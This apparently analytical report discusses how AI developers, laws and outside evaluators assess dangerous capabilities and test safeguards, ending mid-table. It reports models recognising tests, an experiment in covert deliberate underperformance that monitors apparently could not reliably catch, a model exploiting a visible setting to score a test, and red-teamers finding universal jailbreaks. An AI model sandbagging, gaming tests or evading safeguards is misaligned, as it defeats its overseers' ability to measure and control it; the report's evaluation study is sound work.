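In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework again. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early tests suggested that an upcoming model called Astra might reach Critical, OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework and intended to involve external organisations, but it did not describe their role. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the change as a rewrite of the company's main security document.

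Reports conflict on who does the work. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, traced this to the *Financial Times* and added that OpenAI disputes it and says the team remains. The second version of OpenAI's framework would permit either arrangement because, unlike the 2023 draft, it doesn't assign the testing to a particular team.

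OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had rated Critical. Under version 2, when a model reaches that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. For the most dangerous models, the capability estimate can therefore stop work before anyone has tested a safeguard, so the people who make the estimate have to be willing to deliver very unwelcome news. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes protections for the research, internal use and customer release stages.

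### Anthropic's move from two reports to one

OpenAI credits Anthropic with the idea of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic introduced them in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its policy, along with internal critique and outside expert input on both assessments. Anthropic said the aim was to give decision-makers a fuller picture of the risk and make feedback easier to get. The version history does not assign the two reports to different authors.

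The same revision gave the capability testers more discretion. Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead asked its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new dangers or prove too cautious. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of improving their methods. This experience supports the worry that a common deadline can make assessors err in the same direction, though Anthropic was describing only its capability tests.

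Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers do not. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI judged that, on balance, being honest about such constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. Anthropic (2026) also said the rewrite would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

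The rewrite replaced the two reports with a single Risk Report. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), last updated on 2 December, still lists it as current. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Each report sets out the threat models, the evidence on capabilities, the safeguards and their effectiveness, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. Between reports, the company publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

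Anthropic's own experts carry out the assessments and draft the report. Other staff then look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about releases. They then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. The Board and the Trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

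A single report makes it easier to see whether the two assessments fit together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, connects them closely. Its chapter on AI models that might act against their developers' wishes claims that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, and later that existing measures would probably limit the harm and that the threat modelling is sufficient. One reader can follow the whole argument, which helps with the gap between two half-arguments that the previous section described. But the policy no longer guarantees even the lowest degree of separation.

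### When Anthropic must call in outsiders

Anthropic commits to outside review of a Risk Report in two situations: when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions, or when the Trust asks for a review. The Trust gained this power in April 2026.

The first rule depends on the company's own capability estimate, because a model counts as "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. That threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. A model would not trigger the rule merely by being extremely helpful to weapon-makers. And if Anthropic underestimated a model's research ability and placed it below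 the threshold, the rule would not require an outsider to look for the mistake. The Trust's power to request a review is valuable partly because it doesn't depend on the estimate.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers, after consulting the Board and with the Trust's approval. Reviewers must have experience with tests of dangerous capabilities and reasons to be candid. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers, and everyone above them in the organisation, may have neither a financial interest in Anthropic nor a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with AI developers such as Anthropic. These fairly strict independence conditions address several of the problems with early audits that Ziosi and colleagues listed.

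Anthropic may remove material from the reviewers' copy of the report only where the law requires it or where it is necessary to protect Anthropic's legal rights. The reviewers can ask questions and, apart from confidential details, publish anything they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. But the policy gives them a right to the report, not to the AI model, so they could find a weak argument more easily than a capability the testers had missed.

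Since July 2026, Anthropic has also been allowed to divide the report among reviewers according to their expertise, as long as at least one outsider sees each part. One reviewer could then examine the evidence on capabilities while another examined the safeguards. That would make the two reviews more independent of each other, but there might be no outsider who had read the whole argument.

The timing limits what a review can change. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the Board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report by that point. The reviewers can still influence later decisions, and Anthropic hopes to have future reviews finish before the Board and the Trust consider the report. A different third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic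 followed its main procedures, but does not judge whether the company's conclusions were right.

For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic aims to improve its internal red team until the team is better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. To know whether it has succeeded, the company will have to compare how well the two groups attack the same safeguards, and that comparison would be useful evidence on whether outside testers are needed.

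### Google DeepMind and Amazon

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025) relies on early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one of the company's capability thresholds. Once a model reaches a threshold for misuse, the company develops safeguards, tests how well they withstand attack, and writes a safety case. It can release the model after the "appropriate governance function" finds the safety case adequate. The company may bring in outside evaluators if it wants another signal of how close a model is to a threshold. Like OpenAI, it does not commit to assigning the capability and safeguard assessments to different staff.

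Amazon's February 2025 policy is more specific about who receives the results. When a model crosses a threshold, Amazon notifies the head of the model's development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then approve the planned safeguards.

The head of development, the first person on that list, has the most to lose from a delay. Sending the finding to two other people at the same time makes it harder to suppress, and the chief security officer has a professional reason to take it seriously. The arrangement does much less to relieve the pressure on testers before they report anything. If they work under the same vice president, they may stop looking while the estimate is still below the threshold, and no finding would reach the other two recipients.

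| Company and version | Who estimates capabilities | Who validates safeguards | Who reviews | Who decides | Independence promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Unspecified staff | Unspecified staff | Safety Advisory Group, for both reports | Chief executive or delegate; the Board can reverse the decision | Outside tests of either kind, at OpenAI's discretion |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Internal experts | Internal experts, in the same report | Other staff; outsiders in two situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the Board and the Trust | Outside reviewers without financial or close personal ties |
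| Google DeepMind, version 3 (2025) | Company testers, sometimes with outside evaluators | Company staff, as part of a safety case | A governance function | The same governance function | Outside capability tests, at the company's discretion |
| Amazon (2025) | A capability evaluation team | Company staff, in a separate report | Senior leaders | Senior leaders | No rule that the two assessments need different people |

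None of the four companies promises to have different people estimate capabilities and validate safeguards. Some may divide the work between separate teams anyway, since biology and building filters require different skills. But they could merge those teams without breaking their policies.

### What the laws and the EU Code add

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Of the documents discussed here, its safety and security chapter has the most detailed rules on who assesses whom. Developers that sign it must have qualified independent external evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to their own tests. They may skip external evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed the process, or if they search early and openly for evaluators and cannot find suitable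 ones.

Signatories must also test their safeguards against attacks, and test them more thoroughly the more their case for release relies on them. This link between the two assessments is sensible, because a developer that argues its model lacks a dangerous capability has less need to prove that its safeguards work. But like Anthropic's rule on outside review, the requirement makes the amount of checking depend on an earlier judgement by the company.

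The Code assigns different people to own the risks, to support and monitor how those risks are managed, and to provide assurance that the process is adequate. The executive in charge of monitoring must not also run research or product development. This separates assessors from builders, but a single team under that executive could still both estimate dangerous capabilities and validate the safeguards.

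California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess both the potential for catastrophic risk and the effectiveness of measures against it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in the assessments. A developer could comply by reporting that it used no third parties, or that the same firm assessed both the risk and the measures.

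OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the California law and to summarise its practices under the EU Code. In it, OpenAI says it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators and people who stress-test safeguards. Such a modest promise can satisfy the California law, which requires only a description, but it is looser than the EU Code's rule on external evaluators. The company's full framework under the Code may be stricter than this public summary.

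The same document defines severe harm to include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In the *Preparedness Framework*, the figures are thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Two teams using different documents could therefore disagree about whether Larch poses a severe risk without either making a mistake, which is another reason for them to agree on a threat model first.

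New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also centres on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Like the California law, it does not require developers to hire an outside assessor. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much these audits contribute to any one release decision will depend on what the auditors examine. If they check whether a company followed its own framework, they might not repeat its capability estimate or its safeguard tests, and the company may release many models between audits.

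All these rules concern independence from the developer, or from the staff who build the models. Neither the EU Code nor any of the three state laws requires the two assessors to be independent of each other.

### How outsiders have scored the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, cited in the first section for Amazon's policy, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria fall into four groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. The governance criteria include who owns each risk, who can challenge a decision, and whether the company has internal and external auditors.

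The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Much of the shortfall came from gaps outside governance, such as the lack of numerical limits on acceptable risk. Without such limits, it is also hard to tell whether a decision is close enough for separate assessments to change it.

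The *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, grades companies on their conduct as well as their written policies. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI received an overall C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. The experts did not grade Amazon. Both sets of scores predate Anthropic's change from two reports to one. A company could do well on the criteria for risk ownership, audit and board oversight even if a single team both estimated dangerous capabilities and validated safeguards.

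## Experiments that measure dangerous capabilities

All four companies leave most of the capability estimate to their own staff. This matters because the testers have a lot of freedom. They choose the budget for a test, the software around the AI model and how to count refusals, and each choice can move a result across a threshold without anyone making an obvious mistake.

### From a threat model to an estimate

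Suppose Larch's developer now has a threat model in which a small criminal group uses Larch to break into company networks. The testers cannot let Larch attack real companies, so they first need a substitute task. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls such substitutes proxies and recommends checking with experts that they resemble the real path to harm.

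The Frontier Model Forum describes three common ways to choose the task. Testers can compare Larch's scores with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe. They can test for a "bottleneck", a skill that experts believe attackers lack. Or they can simulate a large part of the attack from start to finish. The comparison takes little effort and may be enough for a weak model, but it depends on the older model having been safe. A bottleneck test depends on the experts having picked the right skill.

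The testers then begin elicitation, using a version of Larch that does not refuse. They might reword prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks, or build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and calls it repeatedly. How hard they try should depend on the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's policy, which ties the resources for elicitation to those of the people in the threat model. Expert prompting could be misleading if the attacker is a novice, and the AI Security Institute suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations with inexperienced users.

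Testers then run the test, usually several times and against a baseline, such as an earlier model or people without AI. The tasks must be different from those the testers used to improve their prompts and scaffold, or the score will be too high.

Finally, the testers infer what the criminals could do with Larch. This step depends on judgement more than the earlier ones, because the proxy may have left out live defenders, stolen passwords or the group's patience, and no test score can show how much these matter.

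### Assuming that the safeguards have failed

If a capability estimate includes some protection from refusals, release reviewers will count the safeguards twice. Suppose an attacker with Larch's full help has a 2% chance of success, but the testers estimate 0.5% because their version refuses most of their questions. The red team separately finds that the safeguards fail one time in ten. The reviewers multiply 0.5% by one in ten and get 0.05%, when the right answer is 0.2%. The testers' estimate would also become useless as soon as someone stole the model or published a good jailbreak.

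Refusals can change the verdict of a capability test, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of the laboratory knowledge that a novice might need to make a biological weapon. Because Astra refused some of the questions, OpenAI also calculated an upper-bound score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. Another method is to leave out the refused questions. That score can be calculated from OpenAI's two figures if the original scores count refusals as failures.

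| Test | Original score | Refusals counted as correct | Refusals left out | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 60.2% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 43.1% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 86.4% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 57.0% | 36.4% |

Astra refused more than a quarter of the questions on hands-on knowledge. Its original score on them is well below the threshold, but either adjustment for refusals raises it above. Counting refusals differently doesn't change whether Astra exceeds the other three thresholds. OpenAI concluded that Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds and, as a precaution, treated it as a High biological risk.

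For harder tests, aimed at the skills an expert would need to design something new, OpenAI also used a version of the model trained not to refuse. This is more direct, but the extra training can change what a model is able to do. The non-refusing version scored 0.35 on one test and 0.45 on another, compared with 0.40 and 0.42 for the ordinary version. Testing both versions and using the higher score is safer than relying on either alone.

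### Why one round of elicitation gives a lower bound

A model's failure on a capability test shows much less about what it can do than a success does. Larch may have failed only because of the testers' prompts, software or budget, or because of bad luck.

Testers can miss a capability by chance alone. Suppose Larch succeeds at an attack in one run out of 50. Testers who try the attack five times have a 90% chance of seeing no success. A criminal who tries it 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

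Measured capability also depends on how much computation a model can use. The AI Security Institute had seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, attack two simulated networks with different amounts of computation, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens and showed no sign of levelling off. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the person running the model.

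An attack on the larger network took 32 steps. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the oldest model completed an average of 1.7 steps and the newest 9.8. If a larger budget improved the newest model's result by the full 59%, it would complete about 15.6. The extra 5.8 steps roughly equal one year of progress between the oldest and newest models, so testing with a small budget may underestimate a model's capabilities by about a year of progress.

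With a curve like this, the token budget can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose Larch completes eight steps with 10 million tokens and four more for every tenfold increase, and the threshold is 14 steps. With 100 million tokens it completes 12, and the testers report that it is below the threshold. It would reach 14 with about 316 million. At $2.30 per million tokens, about what the newest model in the institute's December 2026 test cost to run, that would cost a little over $700, which a criminal group could easily afford.

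More inference compute helps on some tasks more than others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports weak gains on a set of health questions, possibly because a model either knows the fact or doesn't, though the grading or the scaffold could also be responsible. The paper describes its results as a conservative lower bound because the experiments used a single, deliberately simple scaffold.

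Scaffolds can also change which models look dangerous. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, ranked 18 models by how far each could get through a network intrusion. It gave them no supporting software because it wanted to measure the models alone, though real attackers have no reason to leave such software out. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, an inexpensive addition undid the ranking.

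Scores can be too high as well. Astra got 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed with the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws, so having seen flaws in training was not the only reason for its success.

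### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Whether a model has a given skill, and how it compares with earlier models | Whether people could use that skill to cause harm |
| Expert probing | How useful the model is in a realistic scenario, including problems that no question set covers | How typical the result is, since experts usually try each scenario once |
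| Randomized uplift trial | How much better people perform because they have the model | Small effects, and what newer models or more practised users could achieve |
| Simulated network | Whether a model can complete a long attack by itself | Whether it would succeed against live defenders or on a different network |

Automated benchmarks are the only tests in the table that testers can easily repeat on every version of a model, and they show trends well. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking challenges. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. But in its 2024 guidance, the institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. It proposed using them as a first stage, which takes days, then following up any surprising result with expert probing or a trial with people, which can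 take several weeks.

This order saves effort but has a weakness, which the institute acknowledged. If the cheap test misses a danger, nobody runs the expensive one.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the making of a virus. The researchers randomly selected 77 of them and gave them access to the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the safety classifiers off, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI, and the researchers had preregistered their main question.

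That question was how many people would complete the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but even this fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

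The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of participants to finish without AI and 40% with it, while a separate group of forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis added later, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

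A developer could report this trial as finding no significant effect, a 40% improvement, or an improvement of up to 160%. The upper figure is the relevant one for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, for the reasons given in the section on theory. The researchers registered their main question beforehand, so they could not choose a more striking outcome afterwards, but a developer can still choose which of their numbers to quote.

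The participants may also have got less out of the AI than a determined attacker would. Forty per cent never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Those who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overestimate how much AI helps untrained novices, while their trial may underestimate how much it would help practised ones. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps together, so the completion rates don't show how many people could carry out the whole project.

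The AI models in the trial are now well over a year old, and the results appeared six months after the last session. A developer could not get this kind of evidence for a new model without delaying its release for months. OpenAI therefore based Astra's biological rating mainly on question sets, along with expert probing and earlier laboratory studies, and noted that further studies might change its conclusion.

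### An attack on a simulated company

Networks are easier to simulate than laboratories. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network to date. The network represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in earlier networks, the institute planted no weakness for models to find, and experts from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the defences.

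The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, gave them a goal and left them to work without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended the twelfth, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median time and cost of a successful run were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

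Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of a capability. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions were below 78%, it would succeed in all 12 runs less than 5% of the time. By the same calculation, a model that failed all 12 runs might still have a true success rate as high as 22%. The institute therefore did not conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was incapable of the attack, and noted that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped.

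A smaller token budget could have hidden even GPT-6.2 Astra's capability. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, while the institute had limited its earlier expert-level hacking challenges to 50 million. Under that limit, at least half of the model's runs would have stopped before succeeding, unless it had worked differently.

The institute describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities. The result is a floor for this environment, but not for how often the models would succeed against a real company. Several features made the attack easier. Zorz lists the lack of a security team responding to the intrusion, a Windows protection that the institute had turned off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's setup that gave the models more access than intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to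 search but also less to exploit. Next time, the institute plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately, which should show how much the mistake mattered.

### Awareness of testing and deliberate underperformance

So far, the errors have come from the testers. A model can also distort a test if it recognises one and behaves differently.

According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41% of samples. The figure was 51% at the highest effort setting and 28% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo had only three days, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how it would act elsewhere.

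OpenAI tried to measure how much the models' awareness of being tested changed the results. When it replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra did something seriously unwanted 53% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference changed little, to about 57%, when OpenAI removed every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. However, this check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't write down.

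These tests measured how a model tends to behave, and awareness of being tested affects capability tests differently. If Astra breaks into a network that it believes is simulated, it has still shown that it can break in. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have held back.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected. Researchers told it to do badly on 400 questions about weapons-relevant knowledge and 50 software tasks, then used monitoring systems to look for signs of deliberate failure. They concluded that they probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to underperform covertly. GPT-5.6 Sol had not underperformed on the software tasks even when told to.

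Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they do not show that it ever underperforms without being told to. But they weaken the assumption that a low score reflects a model's full ability. A developer arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability now needs some evidence that the model performed as well as it could, in addition to the low score.

### The same model, measured from inside and outside

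Outside evaluators tested Astra in both biology and hacking, so their results can be set beside OpenAI's.

OpenAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, got similar results when each tested Astra on SecureBio's virology questions. SecureBio, which excludes refused questions, got 57.8%. Excluding them from OpenAI's results gives the 60.2% in the table above, a difference equivalent to about eight of the 322 questions. Because both used the same questions, the agreement mainly shows that OpenAI ran the test properly. If good answers to these questions are a poor guide to what a novice can do in a laboratory, as the trial with novices suggests, both estimates are wrong in the same way.

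SecureBio learned more from tests that were not in OpenAI's set. On two other sets of questions, Astra did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or somewhat worse. When SecureBio asked the models to rebuild biological AI tools from published papers, a version of Astra that did not refuse reached 83% of the original tools' performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Question-and-answer tests alone would have shown little sign of this improvement.

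Hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra differed on the most important point, which was whether the model broke into "hardened", or well-protected, targets. The ability to do this by itself is part of OpenAI's definition of its Critical level. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports giving the model 226 challenges on real software and devices. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of its successful attacks were against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts watched Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and OpenAI rated the model Critical.

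OpenAI and Irregular could have reached different results without either making a mistake, because they used different targets and elicitation methods. OpenAI let Astra use the internet and up to 64 additional AI agents, at a very high effort setting, and the browser attack took 41 hours in total. Irregular tested without public internet access. Astra's failure to solve any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges is also weak evidence about its ability, because even if it could solve a third of all such challenges, it would fail all seven about 6% of the time.

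Three months later, the AI Security Institute's test on Zero Energy supported OpenAI's higher estimate. Thesis9 reports that the institute said so directly, citing the models' ability to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. The mistake in the network's setup weakens this support somewhat, but the institute is independent of both OpenAI and Irregular and had built the network itself.

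In this case OpenAI's estimate was higher than the outside evaluator's, even though a high rating brought the company delays and extra work. The theory about incentives predicts that the developer's estimate would be lower. One case is weak evidence against the theory, especially as OpenAI was under scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in and may also benefit from a reputation for powerful models. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI could put more effort into elicitation than the evaluator could. If so, an outside test with less access or a smaller budget can add to a developer's estimate but is a poor replacement for it.

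### Which errors a second team would catch

A second team is most useful for catching weak elicitation. It can discover that the first team stopped too early if it has its own budget and builds its own scaffold, but it will probably repeat the error if it inherits the first team's prompts and token limit.

A second reader is enough to catch some errors. Anyone with OpenAI's original and adjusted scores can check how much the refusals matter. Reading transcripts can also expose faults in a test. In one biology test that OpenAI has since retired, some early versions of Astra worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a setting that the testers had left visible. OpenAI's staff found this fault themselves. They also found that Astra's first attack on the browser had been against a copy with some protections missing. An outsider could find such faults too, but only with the transcripts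 and details of the setup.

Thresholds leave more room for bias because there is often no correct answer to check them against. OpenAI set the thresholds for its four newest biology tests after internal discussion and, for three of them, a survey of 14 outside experts. It says that setting them was difficult. Astra scored below all four thresholds. On three tests, it scored so far below that a modest change in the threshold would not affect the result, but on the fourth it scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. A separate panel that chose its own threshold before seeing any scores would be a useful check on the fourth test.

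Two teams could easily share the remaining errors. A mistaken threat model would affect both estimates, and a model that underperforms whenever it recognises a test can mislead both teams. Using different methods would help more than using different people. For example, a team that trains the model further on the task may recover an ability that a team using only prompts would miss.

To catch most of these errors, the second team has to make its own capability estimate. A team that only tests the safeguards would not do this, since it works mainly with the protected model and sees the dangerous capability only when an attack succeeds. Assigning the two assessments to different people therefore does little to correct an underestimated capability, unless the safeguard testers can also use the unprotected model and have time to report anything the model does better than the capability testers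 estimated.

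## Experiments that test safeguards

Capability testers try to find out whether an AI model can do something dangerous. Safeguard testers assume that it can and measure how much work it takes to get the protected version to do it. They usually report how many hours this took or how many questions the model answered. Either number is hard to interpret without an estimate of how long a real attacker would keep trying.

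### From a claim to a residual risk

The AI Security Institute recommends five steps in its 2025 principles for testing safeguards against misuse. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop, and its assumptions. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans when to test them again, and decides whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough. The institute advises developers to have third parties gather or check some of the evidence, and sees value in showing them the final argument.

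In the first worked example, the developer relied on the claim that a novice with an ordinary account and less than $30,000 would need 80 extra days to get 400 useful answers. A red team could prove this false because it specifies the attacker's skill, money and access, the amount of help that would be dangerous, and the delay the safeguards must cause. A claim like "Larch resists jailbreaks" is too vague to test.

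The red team must be at least as good as the attackers it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them a wage plus a bonus for the risk they expose, and drop those who do much worse than the rest. A public bounty programme, which pays only for results, would add variety. Both groups could use anything a novice could get, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a looser filter, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the testers.

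Testers also need to attack the complete product. Customers rarely get access to a bare model, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing the system around it as well. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty programme in which Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a new set of filters. One participant appeared to have defeated the filters completely, but the cause was a mistake in how Anthropic had installed them, which testing the filters alone would not have revealed.

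The test version can also be stricter than anything a company would release. The filters in that bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, so the results could not show how well a usable version would resist attacks.

### Assuming that the capability is real

Safeguard testers should not let doubts about a model's abilities affect how they score a breach. Suppose capability testers estimate that an attacker with Larch's full help has a 2% chance of success. The red team gets full help in three attempts out of ten, but records only one as serious because it doubts that the advice in the other two would have worked. The release reviewers multiply 2% by one in ten and get 0.2%. They should have multiplied by three in ten and got 0.6%, because the 2% already allows for advice that doesn't work.

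The capability estimate may also rise after release, as users find better ways to use the model. If the red team assumed from the start that Larch's help is dangerous, its measurements will remain useful when that happens, provided attackers still need the same kind of help.

Testers also have to check how good a jailbroken model's answers are, because a jailbreak can make the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model's accuracy on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first jailbreak and to 49% with the second. Guessing would get about 25%, so an attacker who used the first jailbreak would be using a much weaker model. Testers can account for this loss by grading each answer against the unprotected model's answer.

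### The limits of a refusal rate

The easiest way to test safeguards is to send the protected model a fixed list of harmful requests and count the refusals. Sharma and colleagues tested an improved version of their filters this way, using 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques they had kept out of the training data. The protected model refused more than 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without filters.

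Real attackers learn from each refusal instead of working through a list, so their later attempts are better than their first. Even if each attempt had an independent one-in-twenty chance of success, someone who made 60 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and could then reuse whatever worked.

A system with a high refusal rate can still be jailbroken, as a later version of the same design was. Cunningham and colleagues report that paid red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work on nearly every harmful request in a subject. Each one got answers to all the target questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Finding one took 27 hours on average.

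Fixed lists of test requests are still useful for comparing designs and for noticing when an update has broken a filter. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 recorded exchanges to choose between designs, then had people attack the finished system. Developers also need a list of harmless requests, since a filter that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

### Turning effort into risk

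The AI Security Institute argues in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) that setting limits on the measured effectiveness of safeguards would make release decisions more transparent. Some of its staff helped write the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, who start by drawing a separate curve for each red-teamer to show how many requests that person has got answered after a given time.

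Combining these curves too early can hide most of the risk. Suppose three people attack Larch until each has 100 useful answers. Each action that would have led to a ban adds two days to that person's time. As before, an attack requires 400 answers and takes 40 days without safeguards.

| Red-teamer | Days spent on 100 answers | Days added for bans | Evasion time per answer | Total length of an attack | Novices who would persist that long |
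|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 0.05 days | 60 days | 30% |
| Second | 12 | 8 | 0.20 days | 120 days | 5% |
| Third | 21 | 14 | 0.35 days | 180 days | 1% |

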